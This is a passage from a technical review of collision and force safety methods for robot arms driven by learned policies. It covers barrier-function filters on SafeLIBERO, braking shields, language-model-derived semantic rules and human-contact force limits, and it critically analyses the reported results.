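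The absence of collisions is expected from the proof, because a simulator can give the person's exact position and the recording never changes. The experiment mainly checks that the program implements the proof correctly. It also shows that the shield does not have to reduce task success.

In a 2023 study, Thumm and colleagues gave every policy the shield and compared ways to make it intervene less often. They trained each policy five times, for a million steps, on a reaching task near a simulated person. The plain shielded policy triggered a fail-safe stop in 2.5% of steps, or ten times in a full episode of 400 steps. Proactive replacement and proactive projection, which swap out a risky action before the robot starts it, both reduced this to about 0.25%, or once per episode. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it slightly.

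The soft alternative was a PID-Lagrangian policy, trained with a penalty for each intervention. Training adjusts the Lagrange multiplier according to how far interventions currently exceed their budget, the accumulated excess and its rate of change. Even after exhaustive tuning, the policy did not learn to perform well with few interventions. It did better in Safety Gym, a set of simpler navigation tasks, where it greatly reduced how often the robot pressed the wrong button, an error that was not critical to safety. The shield could not prevent these errors, because a correct button becomes a wrong one the instant the robot touches it, so even a stopped robot can break the rule.

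The same group later built a shield into Human-Robot Gym, a benchmark with eight simulated collaboration tasks. Researchers can use the benchmark to compare learning methods that all have the same protection.

### Training vision-language-action models for safety

Vision-language-action models brought much larger networks and a wider range of tasks. SafeVLA, which trains such a model under a budget for safety violations, is the usual reference point for soft methods. *ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises such budgets because they often leave some violations in place or make the robot too cautious. It adds a critic, a second network that estimates from camera images whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. If it can, training rewards progress on the task, but near unsafe states training concentrates on recovery. A vision-language model provides the safety labels by scoring scenes against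 a written rubric, so people don't have to label every step by hand.

Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, *ShieldVLA* reports a 57% lower cumulative safety cost on average, and a success rate 13 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's. A lower safety cost may not mean fewer collisions. If each step in contact costs one point, a policy that shortens its contacts from ten steps to four cuts the cost by 60% but still hits just as many things. The policy also learns nothing about hazards that the scoring model misses.

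Most comparisons test trained policies against other trained policies, or filters against other filters. *SafeDojo* (2026) is an exception that compares its own safety training with ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a control barrier function. Its policy trains inside a world model, a network that predicts the images that would follow an action, and learns from the safety costs predicted for those images. Because the simulator is itself a learned model, its errors can become errors in the policy.

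### A filter for a model that sees

A barrier function needs the position and shape of the obstacle, but a vision-language-action model works directly from images. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a filter called AEGIS. At the start of a task, a vision-language model uses the instruction and an image of the scene to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, depth cameras measure it, and the program fits an ellipsoid around it. A barrier function then keeps a second ellipsoid, around the robot's gripper, from touching the first.

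SafeLIBERO, created for this test, adds obstacles to 16 tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks for a Franka arm. Each task has two arrangements of obstacles, one near the target object and one in the arm's path. Each arrangement was run for 50 episodes, giving 1,600 in total. The policy was π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence.

Without a filter, π0.5 collided in 82.9% of episodes and completed 57.8% of tasks. With the AEGIS filter, it collided in 31.1% and completed 67.5%. Success rose because the unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid the object the arm was supposed to pick up. However, in the suite of longer tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in π0.5's training data, such as high above the table. The policy may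 then behave erratically and fail to return to the goal.

Almost a third of episodes with AEGIS contained a collision, despite a theorem that the gripper will not hit the obstacle. The theorem assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions mainly to wrongly identified obstacles, inaccurate positions and measurements that make the obstacle look too small. Their own program can cause the last of these errors, because it removes stray measurements by discarding the 20% of points furthest from the object's centre, which on a bottle may include the neck. The arm's other links can also hit things, because the filter covers only the gripper.

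### Later filters on the same benchmark

Three studies from 2026 extend the idea in different directions, and each of them tested π0.5 on SafeLIBERO.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Their program builds a map of all occupied space from depth measurements and solves Poisson's equation in the free space around it:

∇²h = f, with f < 0 in free space and h = 0 on every obstacle surface

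The solution h is like a rubber sheet pinned down at every surface and pushed up by air everywhere else. It is positive in free space and changes smoothly, so it can serve as a barrier function for any number of obstacles of any shape. The filter enforces the barrier condition at hundreds of points spread over the arm and the held object. It also widens every obstacle by the spacing between these points so nothing can slip between them.

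*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) keeps the single obstacle ellipsoid of AEGIS but guards five ellipsoids along the gripper, wrist and forearm. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) guards only the gripper but treats every object as an obstacle except the one the robot is reaching for. It compares its filter with a simplified version of AEGIS, which receives the obstacle's true position from the simulator once, at the start.

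The table shows results with stationary obstacles, as percentages of episodes. The figures for Park and colleagues are averages over their four suites and two obstacle arrangements.

| Tested by | Method | Collision | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Unfiltered | 82.9 | 57.8 | – |
| | AEGIS | 31.1 | 67.5 | – |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Unfiltered | 76.9 | 49.1 | 18.3 |
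| | AEGIS | 27.0 | 68.1 | 54.4 |
| | Full-body filter | 8.8 | 55.5 | 52.1 |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Unfiltered | 83.4 | 60.0 | 15.1 |
| | AEGIS | 30.8 | 64.9 | 49.8 |
| | Multi-link filter | 27.0 | 60.3 | 51.7 |
| Park and colleagues | Unfiltered | 82.3 | 56.4 | 15.8 |
| | Obstacle fixed at start | 20.8 | 70.4 | 59.4 |
| | Attention-guided filter | 27.4 | 69.3 | 56.8 |

The studies define collisions and success somewhat differently, so small differences between their results mean little. But collisions occurred in 27% to 31% of episodes with AEGIS in three evaluations, two of them by other groups, so its benefit is one of the better-established results in this field.

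The full-body filter had a third as many collisions as AEGIS but completed fewer tasks, so the two finished about the same share of tasks without a collision. If the obstacle is a milk carton, they are about equally good. Near people, the full-body filter would be the better choice, because failing to finish a task is clearly better than hitting someone. Much of its advantage came from protecting the held object. When Wilkinson and colleagues removed that protection, the collision rate rose from 8.8% to 23.3%.

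When a filter prevents a collision, the robot often still fails to finish its task. In the test by Agarwal and Raghunathan, the arm avoided the obstacle but failed its task in 1.5% of episodes without a filter, and in 21.9% with a filter that guarded the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper. The policy receives no signal that the filter has changed its commands, so it may keep issuing commands for a route that the filter blocks.

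*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies constraints while the model generates its actions. In the suite that varies the target object, this method collided in 16% of episodes and completed 86% of tasks, compared with 25% and 80% for AEGIS. However, its runs in one scenario averaged 484 steps, whereas Hu and colleagues stop runs in this suite after 300. The method evidently had more time, which may account for some of its extra successes. Performance also depended heavily on the scene, as AEGIS avoided the obstacle in every episode of two scenarios but in only 32% of episodes in another.

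### Obstacles that move

AEGIS identifies the obstacle only once, because its vision-language model is too slow to run at every step. Park and colleagues instead use one of π0.5's many attention heads, which weigh how relevant each part of an image is to the next output. They found that this head reliably marks the object the robot is about to approach, and reading it takes less than a millisecond. The filter treats everything else as an obstacle and updates the obstacles' positions 20 times a second.

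For each obstacle, the filter measures the gap between two ellipsoids along a direction n:

h = nᵀ(c_R − c_O) − √(nᵀQ_R n) − √(nᵀQ_O n)

c_R and c_O are the centres of the gripper's and the obstacle's ellipsoids, and the square roots are how far each ellipsoid extends along n. If h is positive, a flat sheet would fit between the ellipsoids. Park and colleagues still call it a practical margin, not a formal certificate. The filter only approximates how h changes during a step, the ellipsoids are approximate, and the arm does not follow commands exactly.

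In their test with moving obstacles, an object travelled towards the arm's path for 1.5 seconds and then stopped. Agarwal and Raghunathan used slower and longer movements, including a small circle, a 30 cm back-and-forth movement and one-way movements of up to 30 cm. They ran 624 episodes for each of six conditions, one of which was a stationary obstacle for comparison. Their filter follows the obstacle by optical flow, which tracks small patches of pixels from one image to the next. They also tested OSCBF, an existing filter that acts on the arm's joint torques.

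| Tested by | Method | Collision | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Unfiltered | 76.3 | 69.4 | 21.4 |
| | Obstacle fixed at start | 70.8 | 63.5 | 25.5 |
| | Attention-guided filter | 26.9 | 69.1 | 55.8 |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Unfiltered | 65.6 | 62.9 | 29.4 |
| | AEGIS | 35.7 | 62.6 | 44.9 |
| | OSCBF | 49.0 | 65.2 | 41.9 |
| | Multi-link filter | 27.3 | 61.4 | 50.4 |

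In the test by Park and colleagues, a filter that located the obstacle only once was hardly better than no filter, even though it began with the obstacle's exact position. Their headline 43% improvement is the difference of almost 44 percentage points between this filter and their own.

The comparison by Agarwal and Raghunathan also shows that the choice of safety margin can easily affect a ranking. OSCBF collided more often than their filter in all six conditions. When they replaced the obstacle's ellipsoid with a larger enclosing sphere, OSCBF's collisions in one condition fell from 31.7% to 25.8%, and the difference from their filter (22.4%) was no longer statistically significant. The original gap may therefore have been due more to the shapes than to the type of filter.

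In a small test of the multi-link filter on a physical SO-101 arm, the arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without.

### Collisions despite perfect knowledge

To test whether poor vision caused the remaining collisions, Agarwal and Raghunathan replaced parts of the vision system with exact data from the simulator in the condition where the obstacle moves 30 cm and stops.

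| What the filter knows | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Obstacle's position at the start only | 30.3% |
| Shape and motion from cameras | 22.4% |
| Shape from cameras, true motion | 20.2% |
| True shape and true motion | 18.4% |

Better vision would lower the 22.4% collision rate by only four percentage points. The other collisions occurred even though the filter had the obstacle's exact position.

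Several features of the filter leave room for collisions. It does not guard the elbow or upper arm, and its inequality uses the obstacle's latest position but not its velocity. It predicts how the arm's links will move, but the controller that drives the joints can move them differently. Most seriously, when no command satisfies all the constraints, the program carries out the policy's original command. Park and colleagues stop the arm instead. Agarwal and Raghunathan state these limits and treat the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

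The full-body filter should in principle prevent all collisions, but Wilkinson and colleagues give three reasons why some occurred. Some obstacles were never visible to the cameras. The held object sometimes slipped in the gripper, so the filter protected the wrong space. Finally, the simulator calculates contact using simplified shapes that can extend beyond the visible objects, and the filter does not account for these invisible edges. The proof requires the arm to move at the commanded velocity, but touching one of these edges makes it deviate, and the error can carry it into the real object.

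Camera-based perception can also fail in ways that an average does not show. In 6 of the 624 episodes that Agarwal and Raghunathan ran in this condition, the vision-language model gave the obstacle a plausible but wrong name, so the filter applied its constraint to a different object. These errors did not change the overall collision rate, but all six involved the same object. A robot that misidentified a wheelchair in this way would do so whenever one appeared.

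### Hazards that have no shape

None of these filters would stop a robot from handing someone a knife blade-first. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes such hazards in a benchmark of 75 tasks. One suite tests whether the robot grasps an object by a safe part. Another tests judgement at three levels: refusing a malicious instruction, predicting that an action will have a dangerous physical result, and noticing a danger hidden in an innocent-looking request.

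Eight vision-language-action models were tested on the physical tasks. Judgement was tested on two other models, which reason about scenes but do not produce the arm's movements. A high score for judgement therefore does not show that a robot would act on that judgement. A model could correctly answer that a pan is too hot to pass to a child while the policy that moves the arm passes it anyway.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark likewise tests whether models recognise dangerous situations, some of them derived from hospital reports of injuries. A later version, ASIMOV-2.0, adds video. The developers also generated robot constitutions, which are written rules for a model to consult when it judges an action. To follow a rule such as "never pass a sharp object towards a person", a learned model has to recognise the object, the person and the direction, and decide whether the rule applies. The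 rule is therefore not a hard constraint, although it sounds like one. A separate model that applies the constitution and can block an action resembles the learned safety critics described earlier, and only tests can show how often it is right.

### Objects in place of people

Cui and colleagues compared ten earlier benchmarks for robot manipulation. Nine contain only stationary scenes, two test physical safety, and none includes close interaction with people. In SafeLIBERO, which produced most of the results above, the obstacles are household objects. Those results show that a filter can avoid a small, rigid object such as a milk carton, but not that it can avoid a person reaching for the same cup as the robot.

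LIBERO-Safety goes further by including stand-ins for people and 462 combinations of a hand and a held object, some of which move. A motion planner generated training examples for it, and 19,664 of these passed a human check for collisions. Cui and colleagues found that varied training like this led to safer movements, but that the models still often failed their tasks. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that safety learned this way gets worse when the layout changes or an obstacle has an unfamiliar shape.

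The obstacles in the benchmark by Agarwal and Raghunathan also move more slowly than people, at 5 cm/s, about a thirtieth of walking speed. Their filter updates the obstacle's position every quarter of a second. In that time the obstacle moves just over 1 cm, while a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 40 cm. In a related test, they moved the obstacle away from where the filter assumed it was, and at 5 cm the filter kept only 28% of its benefit.

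People also react to robots, but the simulated worker in Thumm and Althoff's experiments follows a recording and does not step back from the arm, push it away or try to squeeze past it. Such a recording can show whether a shield handles realistic body movements, but not what a startled person does when the arm suddenly brakes.

Simulated collisions also provide little information about injury. SafeLIBERO's usual rule counts a collision when the obstacle moves by more than 1 mm, so a light brush and a violent blow count equally. Agarwal and Raghunathan found that obstacles moved a median of 148 mm in collisions without a filter and 33 mm with the wrist and forearm guarded. This suggests gentler collisions, but the limit for a person's chest is a force in newtons, which can't be compared with the distance a carton slides. The number of contacts also depends on the simulator. Wilkinson and colleagues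 found that visible objects overlapped in 89% of the collisions recorded for the unfiltered policy, but in only 41% of those recorded with their filter. They excluded recorded contacts that they could identify as artefacts.

A large number of episodes can also make a result look more certain than it is. Wilkinson and colleagues report an avoidance rate of 91.2% for their filter, plus or minus 1.4 points, a margin calculated as if all 1,600 episodes were independent. But the episodes come from only 32 scenes, and those in the same scene tend to succeed or fail together. Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore average the results within each scene and treat each average as one sample.

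Simulation is in principle well suited to finding rare failures, because a simulator could run a million episodes. By the rule of three, even 1,600 independent episodes without a collision would show that the collision rate is below 0.19%. But a hundred episodes would be enough to reveal collisions with current filters, since even the best of them on SafeLIBERO collides in almost 9% of episodes.

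## Tests on physical robots and with human participants

Somebody has to reset the objects after every run on a physical robot, so researchers do tens of runs rather than thousands, which is too few to measure rare failures. But physical tests involve real cameras, motors and sometimes people, and they show much more clearly than the simulations why filtered robots often fail their tasks.

### Filters and unfamiliar situations

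A policy that learns from demonstrations is reliable only in situations like the demonstrated ones. When a filter pushes the arm sideways around a vase, the wrist camera films the table from an angle that was not in any demonstration, and the policy's next command may be useless. Engineers call this mismatch between training and use a distribution shift. Hu and colleagues suspected a distribution shift when their filter pushed a simulated arm high above the table.

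Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured the effect on a Franka Panda arm with two tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and closing a small drawer. In every run, an obstacle stood on the shortest path to the goal. They tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, and trained each on 200 demonstrations per task. Fifty of these were always the same, and the other 150 came from one of three sets:

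- **Ordinary:** obstacles stood on the table but not in the way, and the demonstrator took the direct route.
- **Varied:** nothing blocked the path, but the demonstrator took curved routes or kept to the left or right.
- **Avoidance:** an obstacle blocked the path, and the demonstrator went over it or around either side.

The filter followed the design of AEGIS. The table gives percentages of 20 runs. The last three columns count only runs that finished the task without a collision.

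| Task and model | Completed, no filter | Collision-free, no filter | Filter, ordinary | Filter, varied | Filter, avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30 | 0 | 5 | 65 | 75 |
| Sponge, GR00T | 35 | 0 | 40 | 75 | 75 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45 | 0 | 5 | 75 | 90 |
| Drawer, GR00T | 70 | 0 | 40 | 70 | 90 |

Without the filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every run, although the policy had seen the same kinds of obstacle in training. The filter prevented all these collisions, but π0.5 trained on ordinary demonstrations then finished only one run in 20 on each task, far fewer than without the filter. Training on varied demonstrations restored most of its ability to finish the tasks, even though none of those demonstrations included a blocked path.

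The individual figures are rough because there were so few runs. Eighteen successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 68% and 99%. The improvement for π0.5 is much too large to be luck, but GR00T's rise from 40% to 70% on the drawer task could be luck, since chance would produce a gap of at least that size about one time in nine.

None of the 240 filtered runs had a collision, in contrast with the results for AEGIS in simulation, probably because each scene was simpler, with only one obstacle to identify. By the rule of three, this puts the collision rate below about 1.2%, but only for scenes like these.

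The number of different routes mattered as well as the number of demonstrations. With the total held constant, success on the sponge task rose as the demonstrator used one, two and then three routes around the obstacle. When Huang and colleagues cut the additional demonstrations from 150 to 50, π0.5 still completed the task safely in 50% of runs after varied training and 60% after avoidance training. Avoidance also carried over between tasks. A policy that learned avoidance only with the sponge, and direct movements only with the drawer, closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs.

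When the obstacles were larger, of new types or in new positions, both kinds of additional demonstration stayed at least 20 percentage points ahead of ordinary ones. In two harder layouts, one with a pair of obstacles and one with an unfamiliar gooseneck object, π0.5 succeeded in at least 55% of runs after either kind of training, compared with at most 5% after ordinary training.

With the filter switched off, π0.5 avoided the obstacle on the sponge task in 80% of runs after varied training and 65% after avoidance training. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%. Demonstrations of avoidance therefore taught the policy some avoidance, but not nearly enough to replace the filter. This is good evidence for using a filter to prevent collisions and training to keep the robot competent after the filter has acted.

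Huang and colleagues support their method with a short proof. Let p_S be the distribution of states that the robot visits with the filter on, p_0 the distribution in the ordinary demonstrations and p_ν that in the additional ones. If a share β of the training data is additional, the distance D between training and use satisfies

D((1 − β)p_0 + βp_ν, p_S) ≤ (1 − β) D(p_0, p_S) + β D(p_ν, p_S)

If the additional demonstrations are closer to p_S than the ordinary ones, adding them brings the training data closer to p_S. This result is correct but modest. The proof assumes that the additional demonstrations are closer, which nobody measured, and it treats p_S as fixed, although a retrained policy will visit different states, so the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments.

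### Braking instead of swerving

A filter can avoid most of the distribution shift by changing only the robot's speed and not its path. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) adapts the path-consistent braking of Thumm and Althoff's shield to diffusion policies. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into a chunk, a short sequence of consecutive actions. The earlier shield accepted one goal at a time and planned to stop there, so an arm following a chunk would have to stop at every point or skip some of them. The new filter fits one smooth trajectory through the points, checks safety 1,000 times a second, and brakes along the trajectory when necessary.

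On the physical arm, the policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds. Its input is therefore the same whether the arm has stopped or is passing through the same posture, so braking does not create an unfamiliar situation. This is the advantage of time-invariant policies described earlier, although this policy is a large network with no stability proof.

They first compared filters in simulation, in three tasks with a ball moving across the table. With a barrier function filter, the policy completed 4% of runs on average. With path-consistent braking, it completed 69% when the arm had to stop before any contact and 72% when the filter permitted contact below an energy limit. It completed 70% with the filter's interventions switched off, so the braking did not measurably reduce completion. With its original controller, however, the policy completed 91%. Converting its commands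 into joint trajectories had evidently lowered completion by about 20 percentage points before any filter acted.

The physical tests used a Franka FR3 arm, with 30 runs per condition. In one task, the robot sorted red blocks into a box while a person took green blocks from the same table. In another, it took a block from a person's moving hand. In the third, it put a fork into a mouth and then withdrew it. For the handover, Römer and colleagues also tested SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. All figures in the table are percentages.

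| Task | Policy | Completed, no filter | Time in violation, no filter | Completed safely with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Diffusion | 77 | 67 | 80 |
| Handover | Diffusion | 100 | 32 | 97 |
| Handover | SmolVLA | 77 | 41 | 80 |
| Feeding | Diffusion | 63 | 85 | 63 |

The filtered robot never violated its limits, and it completed about as many tasks as the unfiltered one. In the sorting task, a violation means that the arm was moving when the person could have reached it before it stopped, not that the two collided. The unfiltered policies had high violation percentages partly because the rule is strict and partly because the policies are dangerous.

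In the sorting task, the policy succeeded in 13 of 30 runs with a barrier function filter and in 24 of 30 with path-consistent braking. The barrier function pushed the arm away from the person into positions that the demonstrations did not cover, and the policy often failed to recover. Recovery usually took a few seconds, so even successful runs were slower on average with the barrier function (35.8 seconds) than with braking (32.6 seconds).

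This does not mean that robots should always brake rather than swerve. In the sorting task, the person withdraws their hand after a moment and the arm can continue. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the obstacle stays on the path, so a robot that only brakes would wait indefinitely. Römer and colleagues designed their filter for moving obstacles and leave stationary ones to future work. A robot at a shared bench will meet both kinds of obstacle and can't always tell them apart in advance, since a person who leans across to read a drawing may stay there for ten minutes.

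The feeding task had the strictest limit, 0.001 joules, because the fork could hit an eye. For an effective mass of 3 kg, this limits the speed to 2.6 cm/s. The 30 measured runs used a printed face with the mouth cut out, so they did not test what happens when a person coughs or turns to speak to somebody. A real person took part only in a separate demonstration.

### Rules from the meaning of a scene

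A robot arm can cause damage without touching anything, for example by spilling water on a laptop. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, use a large language model to turn such common-sense dangers into barrier functions. The robot first builds a labelled three-dimensional map of the scene from 50 to 200 depth images. The program then queries the language model about each object and each of 12 spatial relationships, such as whether it is unsafe to hold a cup of water above the laptop. If so, the program extends the laptop's shape upward beyond the arm's reach, and a barrier function keeps the gripper out of the resulting column.

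The language model also identifies objects near which the robot should be cautious. If h measures how far the gripper is from a forbidden region, the filter normally requires ḣ ≥ −h². Near these objects it requires ḣ ≥ −¼h², so the gripper may approach only a quarter as fast.

In the main test, people steered a Franka FR3 arm by remote control as it held different objects, for 40 recorded trajectories without a filter, 40 with a filter for collisions only and 40 with the full filter. In the scene with a cup of water above a laptop and books, the arm broke a rule 59% of the time without a filter and 42% of the time with the collision filter. With the full filter, it broke no rules in any scene. Brunke and colleagues also applied the filter to diffusion policies in a real kitchen, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup into a microwave and a pressurised can onto a stove.

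This perfect record covers only the rules that the language model produced. If the model produces no rule for a danger, the filter does not guard against that danger and the count does not include it. In a separate test with more than 50 known rules, the model found 99% of them when the program asked about one relationship at a time, but only 60% of the rules it proposed were correct. When the program asked for all the rules at once, the model found 78%, and only 29% of its proposals were correct. Unnecessary rules do no harm in themselves, but they leave the robot less room to work in. The researchers had also adjusted the final prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on their validation data, so results may well be worse in a new kitchen.

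To keep a cup upright, the filter penalizes rotation instead of strictly limiting it, because a strict limit might leave it with no permissible command. The penalty reduced the median rotation speed by 75%. The filter may still tilt the cup to avoid a collision, which is a sensible priority unless a spill could burn someone, such as a person sitting below a cup of hot tea. The scenes were stationary, apart from the objects the robot moved.

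In a small user study, people transported bottles by remote control to record training data. They completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and broke no rules, compared with 120 an hour without it, when they broke rules 5% of the time. The filter did not slow these operators down, but a barrier function nearly disabled some of the learned policies described above. People can see what the filter is doing and steer around it, which a learned policy can do only if its training has prepared it for the positions it ends up in.

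### Taking a screw from an open palm

Some tasks require the robot to touch a person. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small UR3e arm to pick objects such as screws from an open palm. They chose 50 N as the maximum force a person should feel. They trained the policy in simulation, with a flat 0.5 kg plate in place of the hand. At each step, the policy receives the gripper's position and velocity and the hand's position, and selects a small displacement.

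The reward has four parts, which favour reaching the hand, gentle contact (the force term), smooth motion, and taking large steps far from the hand and small steps close to it. Mulkana and colleagues added these parts in stages and tested each version in 1,000 simulated episodes. With the reward for reaching alone, the force exceeded 50 N in 52% of episodes. Adding the force term reduced this to 13%. With all four parts it fell to 0.2%, and the median peak force was below 10 N. The final version also doubled the weight of the force term, so the smoothness and distance terms may not account for all of the last improvement.

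The force term shows how soft a learned limit can be. The paper gives one formula for forces below 50 N and another for forces above it, but both simplify to 50 − F, where F is the force in newtons, so each additional newton lowers the reward by the same amount on either side of 50 N. Reaching the hand earns 500 points and the force term is doubled, so contact earns 500 + 2(50 − F) points from these two parts of the reward, which stays positive up to 300 N. A run that ends with a 200 N blow can therefore score better than one in which the gripper never reaches the hand. Training made hard blows rare because gentle contact scores higher, but it did not forbid them.

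The paper's safety figures are not quite consistent. It reports one violation in 1,000 episodes, which is 0.1%, but gives the violation rate as 0.2%. For constrained policy optimisation, one of its two comparison methods, it lists seven violations and a rate of 2.41%, which would mean about 290 episodes. If one violation in 1,000 is right, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.47%.

The other comparison method, SAC-Lagrangian, trains the policy under a cost budget. It had the same violation rate as ContactRL, so the experiment does not show that a carefully designed reward is safer than a budget. ContactRL did perform the task better, succeeding in 87% of episodes compared with 56% for SAC-Lagrangian and 33% for constrained policy optimisation, and it moved much more smoothly than either.

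For the physical robot, Mulkana and colleagues added a hard limit on kinetic energy:

½mv² ≤ 0.30 J, with m = 0.93 kg

This allows a speed of up to √(2 × 0.30/0.93), or 0.80 m/s. If the policy outputs a higher speed, the filter reduces it without changing the direction of motion.

Twelve healthy volunteers then held out five objects in two hand positions, three times each, for a total of 360 handovers. The force at right angles to the palm stayed below 10 N in all of them and below 7 N in 95%. Cylinders and screws produced the highest forces and cubes the lowest. These comparisons between objects may not include all twelve volunteers, because the paper's statistics have 28 and 7 degrees of freedom, which fit eight participants. Twelve would give 44 and 11.

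### An energy limit is not a force limit

Mulkana and colleagues say that the energy limit guarantees a contact force below 50 N, but the collision model from ISO/TS 15066, F = v√(μk), gives 125 N at 0.80 m/s. This calculation uses ContactRL's own values for the two masses, 0.93 kg and 0.5 kg, which give a reduced mass μ of 0.325 kg. It also uses the specification's stiffness for a hand, k = 75 N/mm, as does *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022). With the hand mass of 0.6 kg from the earlier table instead of 0.5 kg, the force is 133 N.

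Both results are more than twice the limit the filter is supposed to guarantee. The proof is sound for energy, since the filter does keep ½mv² below 0.30 J. But force also depends on the hand's mass and stiffness, which the filter's inequality leaves out. To keep the force on a 0.6 kg hand below 50 N in this model, the robot would have to stay below 0.30 m/s, with an energy limit of about 0.04 J. The existing limit does keep the impact force below the 280 N that the specification allows for a brief blow to the back of the hand, which is a useful guarantee but a much weaker one than the paper claims.

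The model may overestimate the force. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the specification's speed limit severely conservative, because the specification often overestimates the robot's mass and assumes that the robot and body part do not bounce apart. Neither objection lowers the estimate much here, because the calculation uses ContactRL's own figure for the robot's mass and the force peaks before the two bodies could bounce apart. A softer palm would reduce the force, but it would have to be about six times softer than the specification assumes to bring 125 N down to 50 N.

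The figure of 0.93 kg for the effective mass of the arm and gripper together may be too low. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi note that the specification's rule for estimating this mass tends to give high values, but even a fraction of its result could exceed 0.93 kg. If the effective mass were 4 kg, the arm would have 1.3 J of kinetic energy at the permitted speed, over four times the nominal limit.

Whether the hand can move matters even more. If a palm rests on a table and cannot give way, all the energy goes into the tissue and the force is √(2Ek). That is 212 N for 0.30 J and about 440 N for 1.3 J, while the specification allows 140 N for lasting contact. Römer and colleagues limited the energy to 0.265 J for a hand that is free to move and 0.014 J for one that is trapped. ContactRL's limit is slightly above their limit for a free hand and 21 times their limit for a trapped one.

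The measured forces were nevertheless tiny. By the same formula, a peak of 10 N corresponds to a contact speed of only 6 cm/s, so the 80 cm/s cap can't have been what slowed the arm. The learned policy seems to have done so, which means these 360 handovers are mainly evidence for the learned behaviour and barely tested the hard constraint. Driving the arm into a force gauge at 80 cm/s would test the energy limit much better and needs no volunteers.

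The participants probably helped too. Mulkana and colleagues had told them to act cautiously, and some adjusted their hands to complete the pickup. The robot sometimes needed this help, as only half of its movements in a separate accuracy test ended within 1 cm of the target. The researchers say the adjustments did not affect the force measurements, but they also attribute differences between participants partly to how people positioned their hands.

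The force sensor may have underestimated the peak forces. It took a reading every 4 ms, and in the collision model an impact with the hand lasts about 6.5 ms, so the highest reading could be little more than half of the true peak. The sensor also sat between the arm and the gripper, so it did not measure the force that slowed the gripper itself. Even if the true forces were two or three times the readings, they would still have been below 50 N.

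### Startled people

A person's movement can turn a gentle contact into a hard one because, as Zanella and colleagues point out, the speed in the collision formula is the relative speed of robot and person. If someone jerks a hand upward at 1 m/s into a stationary 0.93 kg gripper, the model gives a force of about 156 N, but a filter that limits the robot's kinetic energy measures no energy. People can make sudden movements like this when a robot startles them.

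In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) studied when this happens. Twenty-nine people sat at a table and answered quiz questions on a tablet while a robot arm moved around nearby. Sometimes the arm approached and stopped 0 to 25 cm from the tablet's edge. It moved at 0.25 m/s in one set of approaches and at 0.55 to 1 m/s in another. Afterwards, everyone practised programming the robot and went through the approaches again.

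Two people independently watched the videos for signs of startle or surprise, such as rapid blinking, jerking shoulders or freezing. From their counts, Kirschner and colleagues built a table of how often participants reacted involuntarily at each combination of speed and distance. A designer can choose an acceptable frequency and read off a speed limit for each distance. The robot then obeys both this limit and a separate one that prevents injury. The speed limit from the table is hard, but it comes from a statistical model of people, so it controls how often they are likely to startle and does not guarantee that they won't.

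In a first check with eleven people, the method avoided involuntary movements in five out of six cases. This result is encouraging, but six cases are far too few to establish a rate. The design also makes it difficult to tell whether speed or closeness caused any startle, because in the faster set the arm reached its highest speeds on the approaches that ended closest to the person.

The usual alternative is to assume worst-case human movement, as Thumm and Althoff's shield does. Kirschner and colleagues object that this can keep the robot unnecessarily far away when a sudden movement is unlikely. A robot that rarely startles people could work closer to them, but its safety would then depend partly on how people usually behave.

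People also differ in how close they will let a robot come. Kirschner and colleagues cite a study in which 40% of participants were comfortable with a mechanical-looking robot less than 45 cm away, a distance people normally reserve for intimate relationships. The majority evidently were not, so a single speed limit will be too low for some people or too high for others.

### Working with a robot that yields

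Przemyslaw Lasota and Julie Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human–Robot Collaboration*, tested whether people benefit when a robot plans around them. Participants shared a task with a robot arm that either took the shortest path or predicted where the person would reach and avoided that area. When the arm planned around them, participants finished sooner, kept farther from the robot and felt safer. A robot that stops whenever someone comes close would also keep its distance, but both the robot and the person would have to wait. This supports using training or planning in addition to a filter.

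Larger benefits reported in the literature often come from a different comparison. Zanella and colleagues cite operational studies in which idle time was 85% lower when people worked with robots that took account of them than in teams made up only of people. That comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the robot's awareness of its partner.

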